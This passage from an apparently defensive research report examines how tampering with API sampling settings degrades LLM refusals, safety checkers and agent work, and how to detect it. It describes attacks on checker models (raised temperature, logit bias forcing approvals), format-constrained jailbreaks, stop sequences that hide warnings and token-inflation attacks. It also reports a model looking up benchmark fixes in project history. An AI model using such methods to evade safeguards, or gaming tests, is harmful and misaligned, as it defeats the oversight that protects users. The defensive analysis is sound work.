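Many applications use a second model to check requests or responses, and that model has its own temperature. Monteuuis and colleagues found that this temperature mattered more than the target model's. They used Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or harmful, to judge each response ten times. For one attack, Llama Guard labeled the response harmful all ten times on 86% of prompts when its temperature was 0, but on only 32% when its temperature was 1.

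The checker may still have caught most of the harmful responses. A checker that catches a harmful response 90% of the time would catch it ten times in a row only 35% of the time. But an application normally checks each response once, so this checker would let through one harmful response in ten.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity in defenses that ask a language model whether a request is harmful. Its experiments compared temperatures of 1 and 0 over 100 draws per request. Some defenses were several times more sensitive to the change than the model they protected.

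An attacker who can change settings might therefore do more harm by raising the checker's temperature than the main model's. The checker only has to produce a short label, so it could still do that at a temperature that would turn a long answer into gibberish. The checker's owner can prevent this fairly easily by fixing the temperature at 0 in its code, since a safety label doesn't need variety.

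### Logit bias and output formats

Raising the temperature shrinks all the gaps between token scores in proportion, while logit bias can change the score of a single token. If the token that begins a refusal leads the second-ranked token by 10 points, a bias of −10 makes the two equally likely and leaves every other token's score unchanged. Logit bias could therefore weaken a refusal without causing the gibberish that comes with a high temperature.

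However, banning a few words does not remove a model's tendency to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that the refusal forms inside the model before its wording does. A model that can't write "sorry" may still refuse in other words. None of the experiments above tested logit bias, so its effect on refusals is uncertain.

Output formats give the attacker more control. The software blocks every token that would break the format, so a strict enough format can prevent the model from writing a refusal where it normally would. The format can also force the response to begin as if the model had agreed, and the model then tends to go on to comply.

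Zhang and colleagues tested such attacks on 13 models. Their stronger version splits the harmful request between the prompt and the format, so that neither looks harmful alone. It succeeded 94.3% to 99.5% of the time on models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By comparison, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 1.1% of plain requests from a standard benchmark. A defense that inspected the prompt and the format together still let 75.8% of the attacks through.

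These rates are far higher than any achieved by changing the temperature and sampling a single response, but much of the attack is text that the caller writes into the format. If the model reads that text, the attack falls outside parameter tampering. The caller is also the attacker here, and wants the harmful answer. An intermediary that altered the format of a customer's request would probably break the customer's application, because its code expects the original format.

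Controlling the output format remains a practical way to attack models that no longer let callers set the temperature. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) notes that OpenAI lets callers supply their own grammars for models including GPT-5, and that vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have the feature built in. Providers can't simply remove this feature, as several have done with temperature, because agents depend on structured output for tool calls.

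## What changed settings do to an agent's work

Most requests to agents are harmless, so weaker refusals don't affect them, but a changed setting can still make the agent choose a wrong command, stop too early or run up a large bill. A long job has many steps at which this can happen.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of making an error at every step, the errors are independent, and the agent never corrects one. The probability of at least one error in n steps is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated tries at a harmful request.

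At an error rate of 1% per step, an agent has a 39.5% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps. At 3% per step, the chance is 78%. A developer who read a few responses would hardly notice the increase from 1% to 3%, but it would double the share of 50-step jobs that contain an error.

Real agents do correct themselves. When a command fails, a coding agent sees the error message and can try something else. If it notices a share c of its errors and repeats the step each time, the chance that a step ends in an uncorrected error falls to

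p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

| Error rate per step | Share of errors noticed | Chance of an uncorrected error in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 39.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 4.9% |
| 3% | None | 78.2% |
| 3% | 90% | 14.3% |
| 3% | 50% | 53.6% |

Checking therefore removes most of the risk while it works, but the same model usually does the checking, under the same settings. In the table, tripling the error rate of an agent that notices 90% of its errors raises the risk from about 5% to 14%. If the agent also starts to notice only half of its errors, the risk rises to 54%.

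Errors also depend on one another. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a test, *FuncBenchGen*, in which capable models carried outdated values forward as chains of tool calls got longer. An agent that notes down the wrong file name at step 5 can carry out the remaining 45 steps correctly and still fail. Other errors, such as listing a folder twice, waste only a little time.

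A good test of a changed setting would record both the first error and what happened after it. *Prefix Executability* (2026) does this for 4,800 runs of tool-using agents, logging the first failed call and whether the run still succeeded. Repeating such a test at several temperatures would show whether temperature causes new errors, makes agents less able to recover from errors, or both. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran its agents only at a temperature of 1 and lists other temperatures as future work.

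### Temperature and task success

On average, temperatures between 0 and 1 make little difference to whether a model solves a problem. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and math. They found no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy in that range. They also tested GPT-3.5 at temperatures above 1. Its accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at around 1.6, where the text became incoherent.

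On two of the exams, the model's accuracy on particular problems differed significantly between temperatures, even though its overall score stayed similar. A customer who asks each question only once can be affected by these differences even when the average is stable. Renze and Guven also did not test multi-step agents, in which one wrong answer can affect the next step.

The clearest evidence of damage comes from *HackSynth* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2024), which introduces and tests an agent that solves hacking exercises. One part of the agent writes a command, and another summarizes the result. The paper tested temperatures from 0 to 2 with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini. The number of solved exercises stayed roughly stable up to a temperature of 1 and then declined, while the share of commands that caused errors grew.

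At temperatures above 1.6, the agent's commands often damaged the system it was working on, for example by deleting or moving essential programs. At 2, the system always became unusable before the agent had completed 100 exercises. The damage stayed inside an isolated container, but an agent with access to a developer's real files might not run in one. However, the attack works only on models that accept such temperatures, and a developer would soon notice an agent damaging its own workspace.

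More recent tests of tool use mostly find that temperature has small effects, though they rarely try values above 1. *ToolFailBench* (2026) raised the temperature from 0 and reran its 1,000 tasks on QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The model's main tool-use score went from 75.47% to 75.60%, and the number of runs that got stuck repeating themselves fell from 34 to 22. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compared which tools different agents chose and in what order. Kimi K2's similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between about 0.81 and 0.86 at every temperature tested.

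Some agents work better with a temperature above 0. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration* (2026) describes agents that generate several candidate actions at each step and combine them, which made their tool calls more accurate. An attacker could make such an agent less accurate by lowering the temperature to 0, because the candidates would then be nearly identical.

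Retries also affect which tasks are sensitive to sampling settings. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) proves that these settings matter most for problems whose difficulty matches the number of tries. With ten tries, temperature matters for a problem that the model solves about once in ten attempts, but if the model solves a problem only once in ten thousand attempts, it will almost certainly fail at any temperature.

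### Invented software packages

Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm, its JavaScript counterpart, so an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name. If a model recommends that name again and the package is installed, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. When an agent installs packages without approval, no one has a chance to check the name first.

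Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, published a harmless package called huggingface-cli, a name that models had repeatedly invented. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though it's unclear how many of those downloads came from a model's advice.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. They found that 19.7% of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. MITRE cites this study in CWE-1434, its entry on badly chosen settings.

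Raising the temperature increased the rate of invented packages in every model tested. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1 and sharply between 1 and 2, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. At the highest temperatures, the open models recommended more invented packages than real ones. Tightening top-p and similar settings also raised the rate slightly, by 1.16% on average.

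Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller effect between temperatures of 0 and 1. They tested eight open models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters in four programming languages. The average package hallucination rate was 29.7% at a temperature of 1 and 25.6% at 0, where the software always picked the most probable token.

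For Python, 24.7% of the recommended packages were invented at the higher temperature, compared with 19.3% at the lower one. The models also recommended 67% more packages at the higher temperature, so the number of invented packages roughly doubled. That number matters more than the percentage to someone who installs everything on the list.

The effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B did worse without random sampling, and its rate for Rust rose from 49.1% to 70.7%. Two other models had the same rates with and without random sampling, to a tenth of a percentage point, in all four languages. Such an exact match is surprising, so the setting may not have taken effect for those two.

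Djire and colleagues also found that earlier studies had overstated how often models invent package names. Those studies counted a name as invented if it was missing from a package repository, but the modules that come with Python are missing from PyPI too. This mistake raised the Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. It affects the absolute rates more than the direction in which temperature changes them.

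Attacks that exploit invented package names already work without tampering, because the attacker needs a name that recurs, and many do at ordinary settings. Spracklen and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter the victim's model. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

A higher temperature spreads the choice over more tokens, so most of the made-up package names it adds probably appear only once. The attacker would have to guess these names and register them in advance, so tampering helps the attacker less than the rise in the rate of made-up names suggests. Changing the prompt has a larger effect, as it did for refusals. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names in the prompt, the rate rose by up to 45 percentage points.

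### Token limits and stop sequences

Temperature affects what the model writes, while a token limit or a stop sequence can cut the response short. The harm from a cutoff depends on how the agent handles an unfinished response.

If a response reaches the token limit in the middle of a tool call, the agent receives an incomplete call and has to retry with a higher limit. But a sample loop in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* runs tool calls only when the stop reason is "tool_use" and returns any other response as final. An agent built on that loop would end the job at the first truncated call.

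An attacker could choose an output limit that cuts off only the longer responses. Suppose someone lowers the limit on the agent investigating a failed date test from 4,096 tokens to 300. Most shell commands would still fit, but a new source file or a detailed final report might not. The agent could therefore work normally for many steps and fail only when it tried to write the file or report.

A stop sequence gives the attacker more control, because it ends the response at words the attacker chooses. If the attacker adds "However" as a stop sequence, the model might write that it has fixed the date test, and the response would end just before a warning that the fix changes stored dates. The remaining text would look like a complete and confident answer.

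The same method can prevent a tool call. Models often write a sentence before calling a tool, and a stop sequence that appears in that sentence would end the response before the call. Anthropic's API returns this as a successful response, with a stop reason of "stop_sequence" and a field that names the string. An application that ignores those fields has no error to react to.

These effects follow from how the API handles each setting, rather than from experiments that measure lost tool calls or missing warnings.

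### Running up the bill

Most responses end before they reach the token limit, so raising it does not usually make a model write more. Raising it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens increases the cost only of responses that would otherwise have been cut off at 4,096, including any in which the model gets stuck repeating itself.

Even a low token limit applies only to each response, so a long task can still use many tokens. If an agent requests n responses of up to M tokens each, the total can reach n × M. A thirty-step task with one response per step and a limit of 4,096 could produce 122,880 tokens.

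In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) exploited this gap. They altered a tool server, a service that gives an agent access to tools, so that it repeatedly prompted the agent to call the same tool and include a long list each time. After a set number of calls, the server returned the correct result, and the agent finished the user's task at a far higher cost.

In one test, Mistral Large wrote an average of 87 tokens per request normally and 57,255 under attack, 658 times as many. Each response was limited to 16,384 tokens, so writing that many took at least four responses. Across six models and two sets of tasks, the smallest increase was about 66 times. On one set, the attack succeeded and Llama 3.3 70B still completed the task in 96.2% of cases, while its normal success rate was 98.1%.

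This attack changes text that the agent reads, so it isn't parameter tampering, but it shows that a company cannot control its spending by protecting the token limit alone. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) limits the whole task instead, allowing its coding agent up to 250 steps and $3 per issue.

Increasing reasoning effort can raise costs more directly. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same tasks at different effort levels. They compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every level, where the extra effort gained nothing. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. It made 28.4 model calls instead of 14.7, and each call processed a longer history. In the study's most extreme case, the highest effort cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

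Turning reasoning off can also be expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with effort set to "none" and 5.4 at low effort, and the total cost was 4.58 times as high with "none". An attacker could therefore increase the bill with a setting that appears to save money. A relay that charges per token and adds a markup would be most likely to benefit, while a relay that charges a fixed price has the opposite incentive.

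### Lower reasoning effort

Lowering the effort setting can substantially reduce how much an agent gets done. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which gave agents sequences of five tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 5.00 tasks at high effort and 3.40 at low effort. In a harder version of the test, its average fell from 4.90 to 1.25. The lower setting also did not reduce the number of tokens used per completed task.

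The effect is smaller in other tests and sometimes reversed. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared six models at default and high effort. High effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On tasks that called for initiative, Kimi passed 52% of runs at default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote more text but made fewer tool calls, 54 per run instead of 89.

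Responding quickly can help an agent more than reasoning for longer. *LOLPlay* (2026) had agents play League of Legends, a video game that continues while the model reasons. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low or medium effort and six at high effort, where its response time more than doubled. An attacker who lowered the effort from high would have helped the agent in this case.

Sun and colleagues likewise found that an agent can fail tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks and failed eight it had solved before. They ran each task only once at each effort level, so chance could explain many of these reversals.

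Benchmark scores can also exaggerate the benefit of higher effort. In the original version of the software engineering test, the correct fix was sometimes available in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra high effort dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. When an agent scores lower at reduced effort on such a test, part of the drop may therefore come from looking up the answer less often.

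Lower effort seems most likely to cause harm by reducing the checking that keeps errors from accumulating. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that at higher effort, agents can devote a larger share of their reasoning to finding information, verifying their work and recovering from problems. Sun and colleagues found that on Terminal-Bench tasks Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both the highest and lowest effort levels, it averaged 12.3 such checks at the highest level and 6.6 at the lowest.

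Those tasks succeeded either way, so the missing checks did no visible harm. Some extra checks also failed to catch important errors. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its answer met a numerical requirement, but that answer failed the test and the low-effort answer passed. So halving the number of checks does not halve the share of errors an agent catches.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium on 4 March 2026, because long delays had made the program seem frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much faster responses on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

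Anthropic had the authority to make this change and told users about it, so it was not tampering. The complaints suggest that a one-level reduction can matter in ordinary work, but some of them may have been caused by a separate bug that began discarding some of the model's earlier reasoning on 26 March and made it seem forgetful.

### When the altered model is the checker

A model that reviews an agent's work has its own settings, as do the safety checks on harmful responses. Changing the reviewer's settings doesn't change the work, but it can change what the company does with it.

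Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 changes to a company's software, and a second model approves or rejects each one before release. Of these changes, 900 are sound and 100 are faulty. The checker answers with a single token. For all the sound changes and 80 of the faulty ones, the correct verdict scores 5 points above the wrong one. The other 20 faulty changes are borderline, and the correct verdict leads by only 1 point. The softmax formula then gives these averages:

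| Checker's temperature | Faulty changes approved at the first check | Faulty changes approved within three checks | Sound changes rejected at the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| 1.7 | 11 | 26 | 45 |

The third column assumes that the agent resubmits a rejected change without fixing it, up to two times. At a temperature of 0, the checker would reject it again. Retrying normally helps an agent recover from errors, but at 1.7 each retry gives the faulty change another chance of approval. As a result, 26 of the 100 faulty changes reach customers, even though the coding agent's settings never changed.

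Measurements support the idea that borderline cases are the most affected. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini gave a different verdict from its usual one 13.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 13.9% and 7.9%.

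At a temperature of 1, the instability was concentrated in certain questions. Each model gave the minority verdict more than 20% of the time on eight questions, and always gave the same verdict on another eight to ten. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so a checker that mostly judged clear cases would probably give more consistent verdicts. Taking the majority of several verdicts also reduces the instability. On average, 11 verdicts were enough to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

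*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests with a similar result, in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 but as little as 70% at 1. But a low temperature does not guarantee consistency. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at a temperature of 0, and 6.4% of its verdicts flipped on average. An attacker's change would add to this variation.

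Several other tests found that changing the temperature had almost no effect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and the models' inconsistency hardly changed. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 was about as good at finding flaws in written requirements at a temperature of 1 as at 0. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers to physics questions with almost the same average error at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

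Individual marks can go up and down while the average error stays the same, which may explain the physics result. It doesn't explain the Qwen3 result, because that test measured inconsistency directly. Temperature therefore seems to matter for some checking models and tasks but not others. These tests didn't go above a temperature of 1, so the example's figures for 1.7 come only from the formula.

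Other settings could give an attacker more control over the verdict. If an attacker sets the token limit too low for the checker to finish reasoning, the checker may return no verdict. An application that treats a missing verdict as approval would then release everything, while one that treats it as a rejection would release nothing, which someone would quickly notice.

Logit bias is even more precise: unlike a higher temperature, it lets the attacker choose the outcome without editing the prompt or the response. If the checker must answer "approve" or "reject" and each word is a single token, a bias of −100 on "reject" would make it approve every change. This follows from how logit bias works, although the studies above did not test it. The attack works only if the model accepts the setting and the checker does not write its verdict in some other form.

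## Why a changed setting is hard to detect

A changed setting can weaken refusals or spoil an agent's work without adding a suspicious word to the prompt, so a filter that reads only prompts will miss it. Failure-First calls the attack invisible to content filters for this reason, but a filter that reads responses may still catch the result, and any program that reads the whole request can read the setting's value.

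### What content filters can still catch

A response filter checks the model's output, whatever caused it. If a higher temperature makes a chatbot explain how to commit fraud, the filter is about as likely to detect the explanation as it would be at a normal temperature. Developers can easily add such a filter. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for the Chat Completions interface, lists a moderation option that covers input and output.

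All ten high-temperature responses in Failure-First's pilot were fluent, so a filter that looks for garbled text would miss them. Failure-First argues from this that monitoring responses would fail too, but fluency alone would not get a response past a filter that looks for harmful content, and the pilot reports no test of one.

A stronger example from the pilot comes from a scenario about caring for elderly people. The model at temperature 1.7 replied that it had "logged and deprioritised" reports of minor sensor glitches and would carry on working. The words themselves are harmless, so a filter would have to recognise that a machine was ignoring a fault near vulnerable people.

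Much of the damage to an agent's work also gives a content filter nothing to block, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, an invented package name, or a report that stops before its warning. Response filters therefore protect a public chatbot much better than a coding agent. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gave 300 more harmful answers a month, a filter that caught 90% of them would let 30 through. The 270 extra blocks would also suggest that something had changed, although a rise in harmful requests could produce the same increase.

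### One altered request in the records

Suppose the agent investigating the date test sends a temperature of 0.2, and a router changes it to 1.7. The two values end up in different places:

| Record | Temperature | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's settings file and log | 0.2 | The developer |
| Router's log | Whatever the operator chooses to keep | The router's operator |
| Provider's log | 1.7 | The provider, and perhaps the account holder |
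| Response from Chat Completions | None | The developer |
| Response from OpenAI's newer Responses interface | 1.7, unless the router changes it back | The developer |

The provider can see that it received a temperature of 1.7 but doesn't know what value the developer intended. To detect the change, the developer needs some way to learn what value arrived.

According to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, the Responses interface returns an object with fields for the temperature, top-p, token limit and reasoning effort. The page describes the returned temperature in the same words as the requested one, so the field may only repeat what OpenAI received. Even then, if an attacker had changed an agent's temperature from 0.2 to 1.7, the field would show 1.7, and an agent that compared the two values would find the change.

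Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of an open specification with a similar layout, is more explicit. It requires each response to give the temperature and top-p that the server used. If a model's host changed a customer's temperature from 0.2 to 1.7, a server that repeated the requested value would return 0.2, while one that followed the specification would return 1.7. A dishonest host could still report 0.2.

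A Chat Completions response doesn't include the sampling settings. A developer can ask OpenAI to save a completion by setting "store" to true, and the saved copy includes the temperature and top-p. OpenAI's *List Chat Completions* states that the endpoint returns only completions saved this way. If a company's gateway uses the company's own OpenAI account, staff can find the changed temperature of 1.7 in the saved copy. A router's customers usually can't look it up, and the router can also turn storage off.

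An intermediary can rewrite the returned settings as easily as the requested ones, because OpenAI does not sign its responses. A router that changed a temperature of 0.2 to 1.7 in the request could change it back to 0.2 in the response. When a server streams a response, Open Responses includes a snapshot of the whole response object in several of the messages, so the router would have to correct each one, which takes little programming. Comparing the requested and returned settings would catch bugs, careless tampering, and changes by people who can edit a gateway's model settings but not its code. It would not catch a router operator who had anticipated the check.

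If the attacker instead edits the agent's configuration file to set the temperature to 1.7, the agent reads, sends and logs 1.7, and the API reports 1.7 back, so there is no mismatch to find. Only an earlier version of the file or a separate record of the intended value would reveal the change.

Changes to some other settings are easier to detect. If someone lowers the token limit to 300, no response is longer than that, and many stop at exactly that length. A router can rewrite the stated reason for stopping, but an agent that counts tokens itself will still see the pattern. Lower reasoning effort usually produces fewer reasoning tokens, which OpenAI counts separately in its usage figures. A router could inflate that count, because an agent that never sees the reasoning can't verify it.

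A logit bias can be the easiest change to expose. A code-review model that can't write "reject" will approve even obviously faulty code, so a tester can expose the bias by submitting some.

### What OpenTelemetry records

Many companies monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how a request moves through a system. Its conventions for generative AI include the request's temperature, top-k, seed (the number that starts the random draws) and stop sequences. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span as the record of a client's call to a model. In the example, the agent is the client, so its span would contain a temperature of 0.2.

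Software can follow the conventions without recording the temperature. An older version hosted by CNCFStack requires the name of the AI product but only recommends recording the temperature and token limit. The conventions are still in development, so a company can't assume that every tool it uses records these values.

A gateway is also a client when it calls the provider. If the agent and the gateway both produce spans, a single trace can show a temperature of 0.2 on the agent's call to the gateway and 1.7 on the gateway's call to the provider. That mismatch would expose tampering by an employee who could change the gateway's model settings but not its monitoring. Someone with full control of the gateway could falsify its spans.

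### Why odd output proves little

A developer who doesn't compare the records may notice only that the agent has become erratic. This is weak evidence of tampering, because a model's outputs vary from run to run even at a temperature of zero.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

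The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds the numbers used to compute each token's score. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

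Batch sizes depend on how many other people are using the server, which the customer can't see. When Thinking Machines used software that kept the order of additions the same at every batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. But the software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test job with a smaller model.

In the experiment, the untampered runs agreed for more than a hundred tokens, so short answers at temperature zero should rarely differ. One unexpected answer is weak evidence of tampering, but if a customer requests temperature zero and gets 20 different one-sentence answers to the same question, rounding is an unlikely explanation.

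Providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check a provider's work, describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens. Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters and made obvious syntax errors in code, symptoms a customer might also expect from a raised temperature. The bug went undetected for weeks, even though Anthropic had access to its own servers.

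Providers also change models deliberately. Google, for example, began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration behind a response, which can help a developer tell whether a change came from OpenAI. But OpenAI has deprecated both the fingerprint and the seed setting, and it never guaranteed that the same seed would give the same result.

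### How many probes it takes

A customer can get better evidence by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. In CWE-1434, MITRE suggests a statistical check of this kind, which tests whether the distribution of tokens matches what the developer expects. It rates the method as moderately effective, because outputs vary so much that no set of tests can cover everything.

In the two-option example, the weaker option appears 4.7% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 14.6% at 1.7. Suppose a customer requests a temperature of 1 and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a change to 1.7. The usual approximation for the number of probes is

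n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 0.047 and p₁ is 0.146. The values z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. This gives

n = [(1.645 × 0.2116 + 0.842 × 0.3531) / 0.099]² ≈ 42.5

The formula gives an estimate of about 43 probes. In 43 responses, the weaker option should appear about twice at the honest setting and about six times at a temperature of 1.7. An alarm at five or more appearances would have a 5.2% false-alarm rate and a 77% chance of detecting the change. These figures narrowly miss the targets because the formula is an approximation. Meeting both targets takes 53 probes, with the alarm at six or more appearances.

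The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Temperature requested | Temperature applied | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 43 |
| 1 | 1.3 | About 190 |
| 1 | 1.1 | About 1,560 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the weaker option almost never appears, so a single appearance is strong evidence that the setting has changed. If it has, 11 probes have an 82% chance of producing at least one. Small changes are much harder to detect but do less harm.

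These figures assume that the customer knows how often the weaker option should appear. A customer who doesn't know could measure it by sending the same question directly to the provider. Detecting a temperature change from 1 to 1.7 would then take about 110 probes on each route.

A company that ran the test every day would also get about 18 false alarms a year. If it repeated the test after each alarm and acted only when the second run also raised an alarm, it would act on about one false alarm a year. This would lower its chance of detecting a real change on a given day to 64%, but it would still have a 95% chance of detecting a change that lasted three days.

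Detecting tampering from an agent's ordinary work takes much longer. If tampering raised the share of failed jobs from 5% to 8%, the developer would need about 380 jobs to detect the change, by the same formula. By then, the agent would have failed about 11 more jobs than usual, and the developer still wouldn't know why.

### Working out the temperature from the output

Counting answers can also reveal roughly which temperature the server used. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) studies how a competitor could copy the settings a company had paid to tune. A customer could use the same method to check a router's settings.

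The method needs the probabilities that the model itself gives to two tokens, p_i and p_j, and the shares of responses in which those tokens appear, p′_i and p′_j. The temperature is then

T = ln(p_i / p_j) / ln(p′_i / p′_j)

In the two-option example, the model's own odds are 20 to 1. If the options appear in the output at a ratio of 5.8 to 1, the temperature is ln(20) / ln(5.8), or about 1.7. Top-p and top-k don't change this result as long as they keep both tokens, because the software rescales both probabilities by the same factor.

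Naseh and colleagues found that 1,000 queries were too few for an acceptable estimate, but 10,000 could be enough. On GPT-3, their estimates for temperatures of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 were all within 0.005 of the true value. Recovering the settings cost between $0.80 and $40, depending on the version of GPT-3. They ran controlled tests on older models, including GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, rather than on a company's deployed product.

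Estimating a temperature takes far more data than telling two known temperatures apart. In the two-option example, an estimate from 43 responses at temperature 1.7 would have a standard error of about 0.4, and 10,000 responses would reduce it to about 0.03.

The main obstacle is getting the model's own probabilities. With an open-weight model, the customer can calculate them by running a copy. Chat Completions can return log probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, but a dishonest intermediary could alter those too, or add noise to disguise the temperature. A countermeasure that Naseh and colleagues tested threw off temperature estimates by about 0.1 on average, which would be too little to hide a change from 1 to 1.7.

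### Comparing two sets of responses

A customer can test for a changed setting without knowing which one to look for. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a set of API responses with a set from a trusted copy of the model. If the API is serving the expected model in the expected way, responses from different sets should be as similar as responses from the same set.

Maximum mean discrepancy is a statistic that measures the gap between two sets of responses, using a rule for scoring how similar two responses are. One rule counts only exact matches. In theory it can detect any difference, but long responses almost never match exactly, so it needs a very large sample. Another rule compares responses position by position and gives credit for partial matches, which works better with small samples.

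A higher temperature would make the API's responses less like the reference set and less like one another. A substitute model or a different system prompt would do the same, so the test can show that something is different but can't identify the cause. To use the test against tampering, the customer also has to run the trusted copy at the intended temperature.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to agents. It gives a model situations in which it can choose between tools, and records how often the model chooses each one. The statistic is the sum of the squared differences between these shares and the reference shares. If the two options in the example were tools, a change from 1 to 1.7 would shift each share by 0.099 and give a statistic of about 0.02. Because each situation has only a few possible answers, exact matches are common, and the test loses little by counting only those.

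### Replaying a response

Karvonen and colleagues' method is stricter because it checks individual tokens. Many servers add random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. The noise depends on the seed, so someone with the model, settings and seed can repeat the calculation and see which token the server should have chosen.

On honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. When they differed, the method measured the gap between the two totals:

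gap = (s_a + T × g_a) − (s_b + T × g_b)

Here a is the token the checker expected, b is the token the server returned, s is a token's score, and g is its random noise. Rounding usually produces small gaps. A wrong setting can produce larger gaps, or tokens that top-p should have removed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with several deliberate faults, including a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.04% of tokens in reference runs fell outside the top-p and top-k cuts, compared with 0.85% at a temperature of 1.1. Their method reliably detected this change within a few thousand tokens.

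The same change was much harder to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the checker allowed for several types of hardware. Even with 10,000 tokens, the method did no better than guessing at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It worked when the checker and the server used the same hardware and software. A simpler measure, the average surprise of the tokens under the expected model, also detected the change, because a higher temperature makes surprising tokens more common.

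But a relay that secretly serves a cheaper model could hide the substitution from the simpler measure, average surprise, by changing the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.0 to 0.89, so that its average surprise matched that of the original. Detectors based on average surprise then did little better than chance, while the seeded method still worked.

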